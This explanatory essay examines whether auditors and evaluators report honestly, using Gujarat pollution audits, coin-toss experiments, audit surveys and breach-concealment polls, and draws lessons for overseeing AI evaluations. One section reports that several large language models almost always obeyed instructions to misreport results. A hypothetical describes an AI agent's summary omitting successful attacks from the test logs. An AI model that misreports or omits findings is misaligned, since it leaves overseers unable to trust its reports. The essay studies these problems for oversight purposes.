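Firms that audited plants under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system. Across all firms the difference was 15 points, so a change in who did the audits can't explain the result. The comparison also counts against the idea that higher fees made firms more scrupulous in general, or that firms behaved better because researchers were studying them, since either effect would have improved their reports at both kinds of plant.

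One weakness is that the comparison follows firms, not individual auditors. A firm could employ several audit teams and might have sent its careful people to the plants where someone could recheck their work. The experiment therefore shows that the same firm can report accurately for one client and inaccurately for another, but it doesn't quite show that the same person would.

The result is also less certain when the researchers compare the firms' readings with back-checks, which are available for far fewer plants. In that comparison, the same firms' readings were higher under the new system by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The comparison of reports alone is still good evidence. If anything, plants under the new system were cleaner, so honest auditors would have had fewer violations to report there.

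Duflo and colleagues mention a companion study that found some evidence that, even in this market, auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more. Some plants apparently wanted an accurate audit, or at least one that looked credible, but there were too few of them to keep auditors honest under the old system.

### What changed at the plants

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. To isolate the effect of the audits, they excluded plants getting extra inspections in a parallel experiment from this analysis. On average, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction.

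Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest, and many of them remained over the limit. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

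The board's record of penalties may explain why only the worst polluters responded. When its inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to fear an honest auditor. In an oversight chain, too, an evaluator's honesty matters only if someone is willing to act on her reports.

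### Limits of the experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, whatever the back-checkers found. And an auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would have a reason to skip them.

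There are some hints about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The researchers did not randomise this change, so the estimate depends on how they model the trend over time. Back-checks may also have had their own effect. Audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system if one of their readings at such a plant had recently been back-checked, perhaps because they realised that someone might be checking there too.

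The experiment also relied on cheap and fairly objective back-checks. Collecting an air sample typically takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to Duflo, Greenstone and Pande's longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). A plant's emissions vary from day to day, but random variation would push the back-checks above the auditor's readings about as often as below them, so a consistent gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Developers can rerun some automated tests of AI models just as easily, but repeating several weeks of expert red-teaming would cost far more.

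The back-checkers could misreport too. In this study they had no financial ties to the plants they measured, but Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period they might begin to collude with the auditors. The two-year experiment was too short to test this. Auditors also knew that the experiment would end, which gave them less reason to protect their place in it.

The plants that filed reports were all small or medium-sized and in one state, and around 90% were textile factories. Their auditors competed on price in a market where almost nobody trusted the audits. Duflo and colleagues accept that a large accounting firm has a better incentive to be accurate because it has more reputation to lose, but they doubt this is enough without regulation. The experiment is strong evidence that having clients pay their own auditors can corrupt an audit market and that better incentives can largely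 repair one, but it doesn't measure how often auditors elsewhere lie.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reform, including the back-checks, in 2012. Because the audits had begun with a court order, the High Court also had to agree, and the new scheme did not start until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fee set in advance. *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), a notice from the compliance company Simpliance, shows that the board was still using random assignment that year.

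The board did not introduce the back-checks. As of 2019, according to 3ie, its officials still reviewed the audit reports themselves and sent no one to repeat the measurements. Several told 3ie that back-checks were "in the pipeline", and a former official said the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions. None explained the delay, but 3ie thinks the cause could be a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. J-PAL's case study describes the reform as a success and does not mention that the board left out the back-checks.

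So Gujarat has removed the plants' power to choose their auditors, but it has no routine way to find out whether the auditors are now honest. Nobody tested this partial version, so the 80% reduction in false reports may not apply to it. The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's state auditor, later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, says that some of the auditors' readings did not match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors at the plants. The chapter doesn't give the size or direction of the differences, so they could be honest errors. Back-checks would have helped the board find out whether they were.

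No later trial appears to have repeated the experiment. Two later projects by the same researchers examine other ways of controlling pollution, not whether auditors tell the truth. In Surat, the researchers tested a market in which factories trade permits to emit particulates, and J-PAL reports that it reduced participants' emissions by 20 to 30%. The market relies less on auditors' reports because devices send readings from the chimneys continuously. In Maharashtra, the researchers are studying whether plants pollute less when the regulator publishes ratings of their emissions.

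Other states showed interest in Gujarat's scheme but were slow to copy it. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) offered to exempt medium-risk plants from routine inspections if they filed a yearly audit by an auditor the board picked at random. This would have replaced inspections with audits, whereas Gujarat kept both. According to 3ie, officials in Odisha said that in 2019 they were still following older national rules, under which companies certify their own compliance.

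In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the national Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment, forbid auditors to have financial ties to the companies they audit, and let the government bar auditors who falsify data. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not require back-checks. They also list audits commissioned by the company among an auditor's tasks, which seems to conflict with random assignment.

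In Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), the environmental policy researcher Debadityo Sinha warns that the agency supervising the auditors could become "pliant to industry or government pressures". Regulators may also lack the staff to recheck the auditors' work, since nearly half of the posts at India's state pollution control boards were vacant in March 2025.

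## Laboratory tests of professional honesty

The Gujarat auditors had clients to keep and, under the old system, little reason to fear exposure. Nobody knows how they would have behaved with no client to please, but laboratory experiments put other people in roughly that position. The experimenters make lies impossible to trace, so the chance of detection in the deterrence condition is zero, and a person gains by lying whenever the gain, G, exceeds their aversion to lying, c. Researchers can then learn something about c by offering people a known sum for lying and estimating how many do it.

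### Tossing a coin in private

In one widely used test, each participant tosses a coin several times in private, reports the results and earns money for every toss that landed on the winning side. Nobody can tell whether a person who reports eight wins out of ten was lucky or lied. But luck evens out in a large group, so honest reports should come to about 50% wins, and a clear excess means that some people lied. Researchers from Oxford and Bonn ran an early version by telephone with people at home in Germany. They suggested that people find it harder to lie at home than at work, according to Medical Xpress' *How honest are you at work?* (2012).

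In the best-known study of this kind, one group of 61 people tossed a coin ten times each and claimed 58.2% wins. If the coins were fair and nobody lied to their own disadvantage, half of the tosses really did win. The other 8.2 percentage points must be losing tosses that people reported as wins:

share of losing tosses misreported = (58.2 − 50) / 50 = 16%

The share of people who lied is harder to estimate because it depends on how much each liar exaggerated. Honest people win five of ten tosses on average, and this group claimed an average of 5.82, or 0.82 too many per person. If every liar claimed all ten wins, adding about five each, then about 16% of the group lied (0.82 / 5). If every liar added only two wins, 41% did. The researchers estimated 26%, which implies about three extra wins per liar.

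All these figures are imprecise because 61 people don't toss enough coins for luck to even out completely. The study's margin of error runs from 53% to 63% wins, so the true share of losing tosses misreported as wins could be between 6% and 26%.

Most people who lie in such tasks don't lie as much as they could. Johannes Abeler and colleagues analysed 72 experiments and found that participants took on average only about a quarter of the money that lying could have earned them. *The Truth-Telling of Truth-Seekers* (Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss, 2024) reports that the meta-study also found that larger rewards did not significantly increase lying, and that students lied more than other participants.

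### Bankers who thought about work

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. They asked 61 of them about their jobs, for instance which bank employed them, and the other 67 about unrelated things, such as how much television they watched. The job questions were meant to remind people of their work in banking, a technique psychologists call priming. The theory is that a person has several identities, each with its own norms, and that a reminder of one identity gives its norms more influence on what the person does.

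Everyone then tossed a coin ten times for about $20 a win. To imitate competition in banking, the researchers paid participants only if they earned at least as much as a randomly chosen person from a pilot study. Bankers who had answered questions about topics such as television reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting. Those who had answered questions about work reported winning 58.2%. Questions about work had no significant effect on 133 employees from other industries, and questions about banking had none on 222 students. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the prevailing culture in banking weakens honesty.

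They did not conclude that bankers are dishonest people. A summary from the University of Zurich, where they worked, explicitly rejects that reading because the bankers in the control group were honest on average. Jason Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, points out that employees from other industries were less honest, claiming 59.8% wins in their control group, more than the bankers did after thinking about work. These numbers could equally mean that bankers are unusually honest off duty and become average at work. Collins accepts neither explanation and thinks the result is noise. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argues that the bankers may have been responding to the demands of their profession rather than to a bad culture. Because the payment rule rewarded beating a rival, a reminder of work could have led them to compete harder.

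Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 768 bankers. At a bank in the Asia Pacific region, staff claimed an average of 5.30 wins out of ten without the reminder and 5.40 with it. Staff at a bank in the Middle East claimed 5.49 without it and 5.69 with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some bankers at both banks seemed to lie, but thinking about work made little or no difference to how much they lied.

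Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). The researchers suspected that only banks with a sound culture had agreed. About 30% of the Asia Pacific bankers also said they knew of similar research.

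In their reply, Cohn and his co-authors focused on selective participation. They said that the bank they had studied had been in several high-profile legal disputes over its business practices (Ritter 2019, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, Associated Press), and that banks with such a history were less likely to have joined the new study. They added that commercial banks may differ from banks that also trade and manage investments. In their view, the replication therefore couldn't settle whether their result applied elsewhere.

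This is a fair objection to using the replication to clear banking in general, but it does little to support the original result, which rests mainly on 128 people. In the original study, the reminder added 0.66 wins per person, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 1.3. Pooling the two banks in the replication gives an extra 0.12 wins, with a margin from about −0.1 to 0.4. A small effect would fit both studies, but an effect as large as the original estimate would fit the replication only if those banks really were different. There are also general reasons to be wary of this literature. Rahwan (2022) recounts in *Dishonesty* that critics singled out priming early in psychology's replication crisis, and that some influential findings about honesty turned out to rest on fabricated data.

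Researchers who tried to test the honesty of AI evaluators would face the same refusals. The developers most willing to give them access would probably be those who expected a good result.

### Scientists and regulators

Scientists may resemble AI evaluators more than bankers do, because they too report measurements that few readers will repeat. Drupp and colleagues ran two coin-toss experiments with more than 1,300 scientists. Participants first answered questions about either their work or their private life, then tossed a coin four times and earned €5 for each tail.

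The 437 marine scientists in the 2016 experiment, mostly from Europe and North America, were somewhat more honest after thinking about work. Those asked about work claimed 2.24 tails on average, against 2.41 among those asked about private life. About 9% of the work group claimed four tails, compared with 16% of the other group and the 6% expected if everyone reported honestly. The researchers expected the same result in 2019 with 864 scientists from many disciplines and countries, but the averages were 2.38 after questions about work and 2.35 after questions about private life.

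Results differed between regions in ways the average does not show. North American scientists again claimed fewer tails after thinking about work (1.99 against 2.35), while those in southern Europe (2.54 against 2.16) and eastern Asia (2.94 against 2.45) claimed more. Drupp and colleagues suggest that a professional identity makes people more honest only where the profession already expects honesty. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They compared 11 regions, some with only a few dozen people, so a few differences of this size could arise by chance. A word puzzle used to check whether the reminder had worked also showed little sign that it had. The North American result deserves the most weight because it matches the earlier experiment.

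The replication of the banker study also tested 272 financial regulators, whose job is to oversee others, 67 in the Middle East and 205 in Europe. Rahwan and colleagues found no detectable lying among them, with or without a reminder of their work. But they tested each subgroup separately, which makes a small excess of claimed wins hard to detect. Overall, the regulators claimed wins on 52% of their tosses. An honest group of that size would claim that many only about 2% of the time, so a few of the regulators probably lied.

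Rahwan also had the regulators play for charity, because their employers would not let staff enrich themselves by cheating. This may matter less than it seems, since a group of bankers who played for charity claimed about as many wins as those who played for themselves.

The table converts the results into the share of losing tosses that people reported as wins, using the formula above.

| Group | After questions about private life or other neutral topics | After questions about work |
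|---|---|---|
| Bankers, Cohn and colleagues | 3% | 16% |
| Employees in other industries, Cohn and colleagues | 20% | 12% |
| Bankers in Asia Pacific, Rahwan and colleagues | 6% | 8% |
| Bankers in the Middle East, Rahwan and colleagues | 10% | 14% |
| Financial regulators, Rahwan and colleagues | 4% | 4% |
| Marine scientists, Drupp and colleagues | 21% | 12% |
| Scientists worldwide, Drupp and colleagues | 18% | 19% |

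The stakes and countries differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. No group lied on more than about a fifth of the tosses where lying would have paid, and reminding people of their work raised that figure in some groups and lowered it in others. The table doesn't support the idea that some professions are honest enough to go unchecked. Scientists, who are supposed to search for truth, misreported at least as often as most of the bankers.

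### Audits as a game

Lying about a coin toss takes money only from the researcher. Accounting researchers use a game closer to an audit, called an experimental audit market, in which participants play the parties and earn money depending on what happens. In a made-up example, a company is worth either $10 or $2. The auditor learns which, and the company's manager will pay her an extra $1 if she reports $10. An investor who trusts a false report pays $10 for something worth $2. The experimenter sets the true value, so he can identify each lie, which he can't do with a coin toss.

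*Can Social Norm Activation Improve Audit Quality?* (2019) used such a market to test whether auditors lie less when they can picture the person they would harm. The investor was another participant in some sessions and a computer in others. Auditors misreported less when the investor was a person. Making them sign off on the report also reduced misreporting, but only when the investor was a person.

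This fits another study led by Cohn, which found that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine instead of a person, according to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*.

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, considered requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report, but in 2015 it decided to require only the partner's name. A companion experiment in *The effect of an auditor identity disclosure requirement on audit quality* (Blay, Gooden and colleagues, 2019) compared both rules with having neither. Each reduced misreporting, and a signature reduced it further when the auditor's name was already public.

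In terms of the deterrence condition, a signature and a visible victim both raise c, but not equally for everyone. In both experiments, personality questionnaires that participants filled in beforehand helped explain who responded, and Blay and colleagues found that people who were more sensitive to social norms drove the effect. A signature therefore seems to work best on people who already have a conscience, and would do little to deter an evaluator who doesn't mind lying.

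Evidence from real audits is mixed. When the United Kingdom began requiring partners to sign audit reports, audit quality improved on several measures, but an earlier study by Blay and co-authors found no effect in the Netherlands, as *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* recounts. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* quotes one possible explanation for a lack of effect in the United States, that lawsuits and PCAOB inspections may already have made auditors about as accountable as they would get. AI evaluators face far fewer lawsuits and inspections, so a signature might do more to make them accountable.

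The players in such markets are often students, and the meta-study of coin-toss experiments suggests that students lie more than other people. They also have no licence to lose and no training in an auditor's duties to the public. So how often they lie is a poor guide to how often auditors do. Comparing two versions of a game can still be informative, because the same kind of people play both.

The finding about real investors is probably the most useful one for AI evaluation. An evaluator usually doesn't know the people a dangerous model might harm, some of whom may not have been born yet, but she may know the engineers whose launch a critical report would delay. She might be less likely to write a false report if she were in contact with the officials who will rely on it, though nobody has tested this.

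### Handing the report to a machine

Evaluators increasingly use AI agents to help run tests and write up the results. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how handing a report to a machine affects people's honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported all sixes earned 60. Because the rolls appeared on the screen, the researchers could tell who had lied.

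Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to tell a simple program how to report them. The percentages are approximate and were nearly the same in two experiments, with 597 and 801 people.

| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Entered each result themselves | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
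| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | Every rule gave the true number | 75% |
| Picked one of three sets of example reports to train the program | Picking the accurate set | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Choosing the accuracy end | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues predicted that vague instructions would encourage cheating, because people could get a dishonest report without spelling out the lie. But honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not predicted. To cheat, those participants had to type in the false numbers themselves, so vagueness can't explain the drop. Having a program report the false numbers seems to have made lying easier.

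The 15% exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who clicked at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. Some participants may also have thought a middle setting was a reasonable compromise. But the main results held when the researchers measured how far the reports exceeded the true rolls, so this way of counting cannot fully explain them.

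Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent 200 pages of test logs and asks for "a constructive summary for the launch committee". Her request lets the agent decide what to include. If the summary leaves out the two successful break-ins, she has not written anything false. She may not even know about the omission, in which case it isn't misreporting as defined here, but her readers are just as badly informed. An instruction to list every successful attack, with the number of attempts, would leave much less room for such omissions. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. An organisation that keeps evaluators' instructions to their AI tools could check those instructions along with the reports.

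Delegation can also remove someone who might have objected. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI agent. About a quarter asked for some cheating, at about the same rate for both kinds of agent. When the instructions called for reporting a six every time, about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, though it cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. These models are now well out of date, and current ones may behave differently. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting, which the researchers automatically added to the end of each instruction. Adding it automatically matters because a dishonest evaluator would not add it herself.

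Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The players had a common interest in a good outcome, but an evaluator and a developer in a hurry may not.

Köbis and colleagues also let participants choose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors are in a similar position.

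### From coins to careers

In one respect these experiments are a harder test of character than professional work, because participants could not be caught, or had nothing to fear if they were, while an evaluator at work faces at least some risk of exposure. Most participants still gave up money to tell the truth. Their behavior is also somewhat related to conduct outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which people who lied about die rolls were also more likely to dodge fares, misbehave at school or deceive customers. Drupp and colleagues found that in countries where scientists claimed more winning tosses, people had returned fewer lost wallets in a separate experiment.

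Such correlations can help predict who is more likely to lie, but not how often they will lie at work. A group that misreports 16% of its losing tosses will not necessarily falsify 16% of its audit reports. The rewards in these studies ranged from a few cents to $200, so the finding that larger rewards don't increase lying may not hold for a contract that pays an evaluator's salary. Auditors in Gujarat, who stood to gain a paying client, concealed most of the violations they should have reported.

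Coin-toss tasks also leave out most of what makes professional honesty difficult. Nobody asks the participant to lie, no colleague will suffer if she tells the truth, and she knows which side the coin landed on. An evaluator with an ambiguous result can convince herself that the convenient reading is right without feeling that she has lied. The tasks also don't measure whether people would withhold what they found, since every participant has to report something.

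No coin-toss experiment with practising auditors appears to have been published, and none of the studies described here involved security testers. The financial regulators are the nearest substitute, but they were playing for charity. If employers are reluctant to take part, a professional body such as ISC2 could invite its members directly. Drupp and colleagues recruited marine scientists through a scientific organisation's mailing list, without having to ask each employer, and 599 of the 1,930 members responded.

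## What auditors and security staff admit in surveys

The coin-toss participants had no clients or deadlines. Surveys ask working auditors and security staff about their real jobs, but researchers have to take their word for what they did. An auditor who signed off on a test she skipped may not want to admit it, even anonymously. The answers also depend heavily on the question.

### How common is false sign-off?

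Auditors work through a list of steps, such as checking a sample of invoices against delivery records, and sign each step when they finish it. In *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, Bernardi and Arnold cite a 1978 study by Rhode, which found that most American public accountants had at some time signed a required step without doing the work.

Later surveys seem to disagree about how common false sign-off is. *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* (Raghunathan, 1991) surveyed 409 staff of the eight largest accounting firms, and 85% said they did this never, very rarely or rarely. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) cites a 1997 report by Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing that 78% of the auditors they surveyed had done it at least once in the past year.

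Much of this gap comes from the wording. Raghunathan's 85% includes both people who never signed off prematurely and people who rarely did. Arnold and colleagues report that about 58% of the same respondents had done it at some point in their careers. So about 42% never had, 43% did it rarely or very rarely, and 15% did it more often. An auditor who falsely signed off on one step last year would count in both the 85% and the 78%.

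But wording can't fully explain the gap between 78% and 58%, because within any one group, the share who did something last year can't exceed the share who have ever done it. The 119 auditors in the 1997 study were all seniors, who run the daily work of an audit and who Raghunathan had found were the most likely to sign off prematurely. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the problem may have been getting worse. That is possible, but surveys of such different groups can't establish it, and Bernardi and Arnold had concluded shortly before that the rate had hardly changed since 1978.

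Even the 78% is compatible with a very low rate of false sign-off per step. As an invented example, suppose an auditor signs 400 steps a year and has a 0.38% chance of falsifying each one. She would falsify one or two a year on average, and 78% of auditors like her would falsify at least one, but more than 99% of their signatures would be honest. The share of auditors who have done this at least once is therefore weak evidence of how much of the record is false.

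Which steps auditors skip also matters. Raghunathan's respondents most often explained a premature sign-off by saying that the step wasn't essential or that they lacked time, and seniors most often mentioned low risk. They may usually have been right about the importance and risk, but an auditor who skips the steps she considers pointless will miss the faults that nobody expected. This would be a more serious weakness in AI evaluation, where one purpose of testing is to find abilities that the developer did not predict.

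### Direct and indirect questions

People admit more readily to minor offences. In 1991 McNair published a survey that asked 150 junior accountants about ten ways of coping with a tight time budget. Arnold and colleagues reproduce the results, along with the penalty that firms enforced for each. The table shows six of the ten.

| What the accountant had done | Penalty | Share who admitted it |
|---|---|---|
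| Moved time from one task to another | None | 79% |
| Under-reported hours | None | 63% |
| Accepted a weak explanation from a client | Counselling | 60% |
| Did not pursue a questionable item | Counselling | 43% |
| Reviewed documents superficially | Dismissal | 35% |
| Signed off prematurely | Dismissal | 21% |

Arnold and colleagues infer that fewer auditors commit the more serious offences. The table would look the same if auditors committed all six equally often but were less willing to admit the ones that could get them dismissed. Both explanations are probably partly true. The 43% figure may be the most worrying for oversight, because those accountants had noticed something questionable and let it go.

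Researchers can also ask auditors about their colleagues. When Margheim and Pany did this in 1986, auditors in all 16 comparisons rated themselves less likely than a typical assistant to sign off prematurely or hide hours. Bernardi and Arnold sum up this attitude as "I would not sin, but other auditors would". They prefer to ask about colleagues, because people tend to assume that others behave as they do. But people can also think too badly of their colleagues, so these answers may give a figure that is too high, while asking auditors about themselves probably gives one that is too low.

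*The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022) reports a survey of staff at the Big Four, the four largest accounting firms, in the United Kingdom. The survey received 145 usable replies from staff at every level from trainee to partner, who rated indirect statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

Two of the statements describe nearly the same act. The first was that auditors under pressure sign off a required step "without completing the work or noting the omissions", and the average answer was 3.17, close to neutral. The second was that auditors declare in their working papers that they performed a control (here, a checking procedure) when they did not, and the average answer was 3.89, close to "disagree". The acts differ slightly, since auditors in the first case may have done part of the work. But the second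 statement also sounds much more like an accusation of fraud, which may explain some of the difference in answers.

Trainees rejected the second statement more firmly than experienced auditors did (4.19 against 3.72). Trainees do most of the fieldwork, so they may have been defending themselves. Experienced auditors review that work and may have caught false sign-offs in it, although Nehme and colleagues also found that experienced auditors tend to blame juniors. The averages don't show which group was right or what percentage of auditors falsify their papers. The researchers ran the survey in collaboration with the firms, which may have made respondents more guarded.

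### Time budgets and unrecorded hours

The pressure auditors describe in these surveys comes mainly from their own firms. An audit firm agrees a fee with the client, works out how many hours the fee will pay for, and divides those hours among the steps of the audit. In Willett and Page's 1996 survey of British auditors, 61% cited budget pressure as a reason for considering irregular shortcuts, 41% cited unimportant work, and 30% cited boring work. Auditors in New Zealand blamed tight budgets mostly on pressure to keep fees down and on poor planning.

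Deadlines add to this. The auditors Nehme and colleagues surveyed tended to agree that deadlines had become tighter, that managers set them without consulting anyone, and that these deadlines interfered with doing an audit properly.

An auditor who runs out of time can report the extra hours, do the work without reporting them, or stop and sign. Bernardi and Arnold described this situation to 494 managers and seniors at five large American firms. In their scenario, a senior asks for more time and the supervisor refuses. Respondents estimated how likely the senior was to take each course:

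- On average, they gave a 33% chance that the senior would finish the work and report every hour.
- They gave a 41% chance that the senior would finish but report only some of the extra hours.
- The remaining 26% covered finishing the work but reporting none of the extra hours, and signing off when the budget ran out.

Under-reporting hours can seem harmless, or even generous, because the client gets a full audit and the firm gets free labour. Respondents to Nehme and colleagues' survey agreed that auditors should not under-report their hours, but also that auditors knowingly do so. Of the statements about what auditors actually do, the one they agreed with most was that auditors under a tight budget do chargeable work in their own time.

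But managers also use timesheets to plan. Suppose a step takes 50 hours and has a budget of 40. The auditor does ten hours at home and records 40. The manager who plans next year's audit concludes that 40 hours were enough and, because the client wants a lower fee, budgets 36. The next auditor now has 14 hours to hide. If she hides them too, the timesheets will again show an audit running on budget, and the manager may cut the budget again, until somebody can't finish the work even with evenings and weekends and signs for it anyway.

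Arnold and colleagues describe this cycle and cite an argument that small deceptions also make people less sensitive to larger ones. The evidence for that second effect is weak. In Bernardi and Arnold's survey, respondents who thought the senior would hide all the extra hours also thought a premature sign-off was slightly more likely, but the correlation was only 0.10.

Building overtime into the basic salary might encourage auditors to report their hours more fully. Respondents expected fuller reporting at firms that did this than at firms that paid for overtime as staff reported it, or did not pay for it at all. When the salary already covers overtime, the firm pays no more if an auditor reports an extra hour. But the sample included only five firms, so something else about them could explain the difference.

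None of this involves a client asking for a false report. The auditor's gain from lying, G in the deterrence condition, is getting a good appraisal and avoiding an argument about the budget. Assigning auditors at random, as Gujarat did, would not remove that gain, although paying enough for the work might. The same could happen inside an AI developer. If red-teamers have two weeks to test a model that needs three, and work nights to finish on time, their manager will conclude that two weeks are enough and plan the next release accordingly.

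### How audit firms respond

Audit firms forbid both practices, and Bernardi and Arnold note that auditors can lose their jobs for them. But an auditor has reason to fear a penalty only if the person who discovers a false sign-off acts on it. *The organizational response to the discovery of false sign-off* (2011) surveyed auditors about real cases they had discovered, what they did, and how their firms handled the cases they reported. It built on earlier experiments and interviews, which had suggested that false sign-off persists partly because people who discover it do not discourage it enough.

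A supervisor who finds a false sign-off can also keep it to herself, and she has reasons to. She already has to get the work done properly before the same deadline. If she also reports the auditor, she may lose a member of her team in the busy season and have to explain why she didn't notice sooner. To take invented numbers, if supervisors discover half of all false sign-offs and report a tenth of those, an auditor has a 5% chance of facing dismissal for each one, however strict the written policy is.

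Firms also influence honesty through what they reward. In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, hired a research agency to find out why auditors don't question their clients more. The FRC's *Audit Firm Culture Report* draws on 21 focus groups with 120 auditors below partner rank and interviews with 21 partners at seven firms. It covers scepticism and the willingness to challenge a client's managers, both of which auditors need to find problems before they can report them. Weak challenge was a key contributor to the shortcomings in over 80% of the audits that the FRC had judged to need more than minor improvements.

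Participants said that heavy workloads left too little time to question what they were told. Some avoided challenging a client because they feared delays, more pressure or a poor performance review. They were especially reluctant with the largest listed companies and with clients in the first year or two of an engagement, while the relationship was still settling. DeAngelo's theory would predict the reluctance with new clients, because they offer the most future fees. Junior auditors also felt that firms recognised long hours more clearly than good questions.

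Senior auditors also described a real shift towards quality in recent years, and participants said firms had become more willing to delay a report when they needed more time to investigate. The agency chose the more junior participants at random from staff lists, so firms couldn't pick their most loyal employees. However, the partners were selected as examples of good auditing, and focus group members spoke in front of colleagues. Focus groups are also better for finding out people's reasons than for measuring how many people act on them.

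### Security staff who keep a breach quiet

Surveys of security staff have asked about a different kind of misreporting, which is keeping quiet about a breach. A breach occurs when an intruder gets into a company's systems or data leaks out. Many laws require companies to report certain breaches to the authorities or to the people affected. The best-known figures come from Bitdefender, which sells security software.

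For Bitdefender's *2023 Cybersecurity Assessment* (2023), the polling firm Censuswide surveyed about 400 IT professionals in the United States and five European countries. Of these, 42% said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when it should have been reported, 30% said they had kept one confidential themselves, knowing that it should be reported, and 40% chose "neither". The report's text wrongly gives the 30% figure as "one in ten".

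These answers add up to about 112%, so some people must have chosen both of the first two. If everyone answered, the respondents divide as follows:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Received an instruction to keep quiet, but did not report having kept quiet | 30% |
| Received an instruction and also kept a breach quiet | 12% |
| Kept a breach quiet without reporting an instruction | 18% |
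| Neither | 40% |

On these figures, fewer than a third of the people who received an instruction said they had also concealed a breach. The true share could be higher, because someone who obeyed might have ticked only the answer about the instruction. An instruction also doesn't prove that the company broke the law. The respondent may have misunderstood the reporting rules, or the company may have wanted silence only until its lawyers prepared the official notice.

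About three in five of those who had kept a breach quiet did not report being told to. They may have guessed what their managers wanted or been protecting themselves. Either way, forbidding managers to tell staff to hide breaches would not stop all concealment.

In 2025, Bitdefender found that 69% of top executives, including heads of security, had received these instructions, compared with 46% of mid-level managers. Executives are more likely to be present when a company decides what to disclose, so they have more opportunities to receive such an instruction. A finding can therefore reach a very senior person in an oversight chain and still go no further.

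### Whether concealment is increasing

Bitdefender has since published higher figures. In its *Global Cybersecurity Professionals Cite Top Threats, Concerns, and Challenges* (2025), 57.6% of respondents had been told to keep a breach quiet even though they believed the authorities should know. In its *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026), the figure is 55.2%. But the surveys did not cover the same people.

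| Year | People surveyed | Size of employer | Whom the percentage covers | Told to keep a breach quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 400 | 1,000 or more staff | Everyone surveyed | 42% |
| 2025 | 1,200 | 500 or more staff | Everyone surveyed | 57.6% |
| 2026 | 1,201 | 500 or more staff | People with a breach or security incident in the past 12 months | 55.2% |

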